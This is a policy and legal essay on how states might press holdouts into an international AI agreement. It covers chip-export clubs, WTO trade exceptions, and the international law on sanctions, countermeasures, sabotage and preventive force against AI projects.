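The threat is weaker against a state that needs its trading partners less. Suppose the other nine states have all joined, and each trade link is worth *v* to the last one. It would get 6 + 9*v* by joining and 9, all of it from the others' restraint, by staying out, so it joins only if *v* is more than a third. If it mainly stood to lose chips, and could make its own, each link might be worth only a quarter to it. It would then lose 0.75 by joining, so it would stay out even though all the others had joined.

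A holdout that supplies chips to others could also break up the club. Suppose nine states have joined and the one outside is their main supplier. Each member has a payoff of 13. A member that left would get 8 from the others' restraint, plus whatever it gained by resuming trade with the supplier, so it would leave if that trade were worth more than 5. The United States, as the main designer of AI chips, is closest to this supplier's position.

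Unlike CFCs, frontier AI gives states another reason to stay out, because a holdout might become the only country with the most capable systems if everyone else stopped. In the original example, an ordinary state facing a club of nine would get 15 by joining and 9 by staying out. If its government valued being the sole leader at more than 6, it would stay out and accept the loss of all its trade.

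China is the state most likely to stop needing foreign chips, and people who want to deny it chips tend to stress how far it is from doing so. According to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper, China's production of AI chips is severely constrained and its chips are at least one generation behind American ones. A one-generation lag would raise the cost of a frontier model in China but would not necessarily prevent one, since a developer can use more chips and electricity.

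### Chips as the price of admission

Several proposals for AI would use access to chips as leverage, as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol used access to the CFC market. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI met the standards of a new international agency. He models this on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards.

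Belfield argues that chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that stockpiled them could not ignore the agreement for long. Governments would start by giving each advanced chip an identity number and tracking it in a registry. They would then audit suppliers and require security features on the chips. They would not withhold chips from states that refused to take part until the last phase.

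*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar penalty but would give states more for joining. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and together keep outsiders from obtaining advanced chips or large amounts of cloud computing. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access too. The benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity or cash. They would give states a reason to join, as the ozone fund did for China and India, but a government that had received chips and model weights might leave and keep them. This was less of a danger with the ozone fund, because a country that had switched to new refrigerators had little reason to switch back. O'Keefe recognises the problem and wants benefits that remain safe if the recipient leaves, though nobody has yet designed them.

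Trager and colleagues want an international organisation to certify whole countries. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from such countries. The import ban would be hard to apply, since a foreign company may have used an AI model to design a car or write its software without leaving a trace. Negotiators gave up on a similar ban under the ozone treaty for this reason.

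Trager and colleagues have a better answer to weak enforcement. They would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. A member that kept trading with outsiders, as members of the small club in the ten-state example were tempted to do, could then lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. The researchers admit that the arrangement could unravel if an important market left, because the remaining members would have to choose between enforcing the rules against it and weakening them. They would make joining easier for small states by letting the organisation monitor companies on a government's behalf.

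### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) has the harshest terms for outsiders. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that many existing models exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility open to inspectors.

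Only members could carry out the supervised kinds of AI work or own the chips for it. Members would normally allow AI chip sales to each other and refuse them to anyone else. Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and own chips under supervision as a positive incentive to join. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, even for members. The United States and China, as the initial members of the governing council, would both have to approve each transfer, because a state might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave.

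A non-party could still rent chips in a member's data centres, under the same monitoring as everyone else. This makes membership less valuable but gives a non-party less reason to build its own chip industry. The draft leaves room to cut off this access.

The draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against a state, inside or outside the agreement, that appeared to be working towards superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. They are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, and whether they would be lawful is a separate question. A state that stayed out would risk an attack as well as lost trade.

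A country that ratified the agreement would also be accepting in advance whatever the United States and China later decided, because the council could amend the agreement for every member if the council's own members all agreed. Some governments might find that worse than losing access to chips. Still, Scher and colleagues are probably right that a club led by both countries could attract nearly everyone else, because few states could replace what those two sell. Two states might therefore be enough in AI, unlike in the ten-state example, where all states are equal and seven have to move together.

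Chip denial would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23, and a holdout could train it with the chips it already had. The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training, but the ban would not bind non-parties.

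### What trade law allows

Most holdouts could challenge a trade ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because nearly every country is a member. States that join an AI treaty could give up their trade rights against one another, but they could not take away the rights of a state outside it. The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most bans on imports and exports and requires members to treat each other's products equally. A ban on selling chips to a holdout, or on buying goods made with its AI, would therefore need an exception.

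Article XX of the GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected scientific opinion even if most experts disagree. That ruling would help a club that acted on disputed warnings about AI. Its members would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work and that they were not discriminating arbitrarily between countries.

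The main precedent on discrimination is *US–Shrimp*. An American law banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles, which in practice meant fitting nets with a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In October 1998 the appeal body accepted that the United States could restrict imports to protect turtles, but ruled against how it had applied the ban. American officials had insisted on essentially the same programme everywhere, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.

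The United States kept its ban but applied it differently. It began accepting other programmes that protected turtles as effectively, and offered talks to the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The judges said the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before restricting imports.

An AI club would be easier to defend if it traded with any state that had comparable safeguards, as the ozone treaty allowed. Certification could work this way if the organisation accepted different national rules that achieved the same result. The superintelligence draft would be harder to defend, since a non-party that imposed the same cap on its own developers would still get no chips. Its supporters could reply that safeguards are comparable only if inspectors can verify them, but the non-party could offer to admit inspectors without joining.

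Governments would probably defend an embargo on chips under Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency. The United States refused to accept those rulings. When China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States again said that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

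An embargo against a rival with a large military AI programme would fit Article XXI reasonably well. A state would find it harder to claim an emergency in its relations with Brazil if Brazil had only declined to join a treaty. A Security Council decision could remove the problem, because Article XXI also exempts action that states take under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

WTO members can also waive the rules, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to stop rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Its participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, so a diamond exporter has a strong reason to join. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a member that stayed out of an AI regime could block a waiver aimed at it by objecting at the meeting.

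Access to a model over the internet is usually a service, which comes under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions. Legal limits may not restrain a determined club of states much. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, and because the appeal cannot be heard, the winner usually cannot get permission to retaliate.

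### A club of allies

Belfield and O'Keefe would both build on the export controls that the United States and its allies already apply to China. This saves time because the countries that make the key machines and chips already cooperate on them. But the United States designed these controls to keep a rival behind, and China would have reason to doubt that regulating its developers would end them.

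The doubt can make the scheme fail, because a penalty makes a state more likely to join only if the state believes that joining will end it. Suppose nine states are inside and the last one expects them to keep refusing to trade with it even if it joins. By joining, it would get 10 in benefits and give up 4, leaving it with 6. By staying out, it would have 9, so it would do better not to join.

Belfield acknowledges that China could see the agreement as hostile but says this would not be completely fair, because the agreement would offer a way to regain chips that the controls withhold. That answer is reasonable if the conditions concern safety and an agency that China trusts judges whether China has met them, but weaker if American officials can add conditions whenever relations get worse. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the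 less a future club could offer it. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, a restriction that would eliminate China's reason to comply.

American policy shows how hard it is to combine several purposes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to many of them. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that the semiconductor industry and others objected that the system was unenforceable and kept American companies out of important markets. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland better, and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". It warned that very tight controls would cut American companies off from foreign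 customers and that very loose ones would allow large-scale smuggling to China. These arguments were mostly about competition with China, so a Gulf government that promised to keep its chips away from China might satisfy the United States without regulating its own AI developers.

A large holdout can also retaliate with its own trade measures. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. In October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. In the ten-state example, each side loses 1 when a link is cut, but real trading partners can cut the links whose loss would hurt the other side most.

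The superintelligence draft avoids some of this by making China a founder, but the regime can't start until the United States and China agree. A club of allies could start sooner, but it would probably leave out China, one of the two countries whose participation matters most.

None of these proposals would work well if the United States stayed out. Taiwan could withhold chips from it, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines. But the Dutch machines contain American parts, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the United States threatened sanctions when governments tried to put a price on shipping emissions, a much smaller matter.

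## The legal limits on sanctions, sabotage and force

A holdout that makes its own chips, or is willing to do without foreign ones, may continue frontier development despite a trade ban. The regime's members would then have to consider harsher measures. A government can often stop selling chips without a special legal justification, but it needs one to break a promise to the holdout, and a much stronger one to destroy a data centre there.

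### Economic pressure

The principle of non-intervention protects a state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference. In 1965 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The United States voted for the text but called it a statement of political intention, not of law. The Assembly repeated the rule in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, and the United States did not repeat its qualification.

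Read literally, these declarations would forbid most sanctions meant to make a state sign a treaty, since each state has a sovereign right to decide what it signs. In 1986, however, the International Court of Justice read the principle more narrowly in a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States. The court's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, explains that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States had clearly broken this rule by arming and training the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government.

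The United States had also put economic pressure on Nicaragua. It ended its aid in 1981, opposed loans from international banks, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent in 1983 and banned all trade in May 1985. The judges did not regard any of this as a breach of the customary rule on non-intervention.

The judges gave almost no reasons. They may have thought that no state has a right under customary law to another's trade, since they said elsewhere in the judgment that a state need not keep trading unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it. On that view, a regime's members could refuse to sell chips to a state that would not join, whatever their motive. Or the judges may have thought this particular pressure too mild to be coercive, in which case a ban that crippled a country's economy might still be unlawful. The first reading seems closer to current law because governments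 impose sanctions so often. But many states dispute it, and the General Assembly has called almost every year since 1992 for an end to the American embargo on Cuba.

The trade ban on Nicaragua was unlawful for another reason, which was that it violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The treaty made an exception for measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. Unlike the security exception in the GATT, this wording did not leave the decision to the government, so the judges assessed the embargo and found it unnecessary. A government planning to cut off a holdout would have to check its commercial treaties for similar wording.

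### Countermeasures

If a sanction would break a treaty or another legal duty, the government imposing it may still be able to justify it as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that the law permits in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The General Assembly took note of the articles that December. It has not turned them into a treaty, but courts cite many of them as customary law.

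The most important condition for countermeasures is that the other state has already broken international law. Declining to join an AI regime does not break the law, so members may not use countermeasures against a state merely for staying out. A large AI programme would not be a breach in itself either, just as Nicaragua's military build-up was not.

Suppose instead that the holdout ignores specific evidence that a training run endangers its neighbours and refuses to discuss it. If customary law obliges the holdout to consult them, an injured neighbour could take countermeasures, such as suspending an aviation agreement, after demanding that the holdout comply and offering to negotiate. The neighbour could not use countermeasures to make the holdout join the regime, because they may only aim to end the breach and obtain reparation. Once the holdout had consulted in good faith and repaired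 any injury, the neighbour would have to resume the agreement.

The neighbour would also be taking a legal risk. The International Law Commission warns that a state which wrongly believes another has broken the law is responsible for its own unlawful response. No court has confirmed that a duty to consult about AI training exists, so the neighbour could be mistaken in thinking that the law had been broken.

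A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube. Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the agreement but that the diversion was disproportionate. In an earlier dispute, France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the American response in 1978, allowing some latitude because the principle at stake mattered more than the airlines' immediate losses.

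The law is less clear about who may respond when a state breaches a duty owed to everyone. The court's 2025 climate opinion lets any state demand that another stop breaching its duty to protect the climate, but making a demand is different from taking countermeasures. The commission called countermeasures by uninjured states "controversial" and the practice "embryonic", and left the question open. Since then, supporters of a wider right to take countermeasures have gained a strong example from 2022, when the United States, the EU and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine, not them.

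That precedent would be hard to extend to a holdout that had failed to consult about a training run. Russia's breach was flagrant, and 141 states condemned it in the General Assembly within a week. Governments also disagree about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures to help the victim of an unlawful cyber operation. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and France rejected this the same year.

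### Sabotage without physical damage

Governments broadly agree that a cyber operation counts as force if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack, but they have not settled how to treat one that causes only lost data and work, as corrupting a training run might. An operation that fell below the threshold of force would probably still violate the non-intervention principle if it was meant to make a state give up a programme it was free to pursue.

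The saboteur could call the sabotage a countermeasure if the holdout had already broken a legal duty. But the commission says that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment. An operation that interrupted a training run would therefore be easier to defend than one that destroyed the model. Countermeasures also may not violate fundamental human rights, which would probably rule out cutting power to a data centre that shared its supply with a hospital.

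Necessity is a better legal argument for sabotage because it does not require a previous breach. Under the same 2001 articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and it cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. The commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Nobody protested, although the wreck lay outside British waters.

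Hungary also pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams would harm its drinking water and environment. The judges accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but they found the harm Hungary feared too uncertain and thought it had other ways to respond. A state that sabotaged a training run would face the same objection, since experts disagree about whether one would cause a catastrophe. The target government might also regard its leading AI project as essential to its security, whereas an abandoned wreck was worth little to anyone.

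### Self-defence before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. A missile strike on a data centre would plainly be a use of force, as would a cyber operation that wrecked its cooling system. Unless the holdout state consented or the Security Council authorised the attack, the attacker would have to claim self-defence.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The judges in the Nicaragua case held that sending armed bands across a border can count as an armed attack if the scale is large enough, but supplying weapons to rebels does not. Other states may use force to defend a victim only if it has suffered an armed attack and asks for their help. On this reading, if a foreign AI agent entered and searched a country's computers, that country could not lawfully bomb the developer in response.

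The judges did not decide whether a state may act before an attack, because neither side raised the point. Some lawyers read "occurs" strictly, but many others accept self-defence against an imminent attack, citing the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

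On a wider view, it also matters whether the defender will have another chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, included this among several factors in 2012, and the British government later endorsed his approach. It is the most favourable approach for anyone who wants to stop a training run, because a superintelligent system might be impossible to stop once it existed. But it still depends on somebody planning an attack. A company that might lose control of its model isn't planning one, and neither is the government that failed to regulate it.

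The best-known precedent weighs against the legality of preventive force. In June 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, saying Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons for use against Israel. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A nuclear weapons programme is closer to an armed attack than most AI training is, because it produces weapons.

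### Protective Actions

The draft agreement on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher and colleagues) relies on self-defence to justify its "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A member may act on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to begin work towards it. The *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack, whereas the draft would allow action against imminent research or training that might later produce a dangerous system.

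The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The agreement's governing council would review each action, but its initial members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to have carried one out.

Members would also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. A partial precedent for such advance consent is the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, though lawyers disagree about whether it would need the Security Council's approval. A non-party has given no such consent, so the clause can't make a strike on its territory lawful.

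Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly the work of the same two countries. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use sabotage and force against dangerous technology, but not that the law permits it. The United States and Israel never publicly accepted responsibility for Stuxnet or offered a legal defence of it, and many international lawyers considered the 2025 strikes unlawful.

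### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects with or without a treaty, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their view, a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks or military strikes if those failed. Knowing this, no state would try to build one. The three compare the result to nuclear deterrence and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

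The comparison between deterrence by sabotage and nuclear deterrence is legally weak. A nuclear power usually threatens to retaliate after an attack, which can be self-defence, whereas deterrence by sabotage threatens a state that has attacked nobody. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so merely threatening to bomb a data centre over a training run would normally violate the UN Charter.

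The threat could stop a holdout's project without making its government join a regime. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it would also give states leverage to demand inspections, since a government that could show its data centres were harmless would have less to fear. That is plausible between two powers that can hurt each other. If only one side can carry out the threat, the weaker state may have to accept whatever inspections the stronger one demands.

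### Whether catastrophic risk changes the calculation

Defenders of these measures reply that the law on force developed for dangers a country could survive. A state can defend itself after an army's first attack, but nobody could respond after human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that other countries must be able to use force against a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it.

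This is a serious argument for changing the law, or for asking the Security Council to act early, but a less convincing one for letting each government decide alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since. An attack might have started the war that American officials feared.

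Mistakes also become more likely as more states claim the right to act. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. Suppose five rivals each have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23 percent. Sharing intelligence would reduce that risk, unless they all relied on the same faulty report.

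Escalation could cancel out the benefit of a strike. Suppose that attacking a nuclear-armed holdout would remove a 1 percent chance of extinction but create a 3 percent chance of nuclear war. The attack would be worth it only if extinction were more than three times as bad as nuclear war. Someone who gives great weight to all future generations could believe it is, so the argument that preventing catastrophe justifies force can't simply be dismissed. But nobody can estimate either probability well, and a strike might delay the project by only a year or two.

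*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this stability would probably not last. If developers learned to protect their projects from covert sabotage and cyberattacks, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

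Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which makes many cyberattacks easier to hide. But a developer could also blame a rival for an ordinary fault, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Researchers disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that powerful AI could give one country lasting dominance, but they warn that rivals might risk nuclear war if they believed it could. They suggest that the United States reassure its rivals by making sure that using AI to threaten their survival would be difficult or would harm its own interests. A public promise alone might not be enough, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. Still, rivals who are unsure about American capabilities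 and intentions might need only modest reassurance to refrain from attacking.

### A treaty signed under attack

Members might use force both to stop a holdout's current project and to make it sign a treaty. But a treaty obtained by unlawful force would be void, so it would not bind the holdout. Members would also need the holdout's help with reporting and inspections afterwards, and a government that had just been bombed would have good reason to hide what it had left.

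Iran was already a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In November the agency still could not verify how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. The agency could say that Iran was breaking obligations it had freely accepted, but a holdout that signed an AI treaty under bombardment could expel the inspectors as soon as it felt strong enough, without breaking the treaty.
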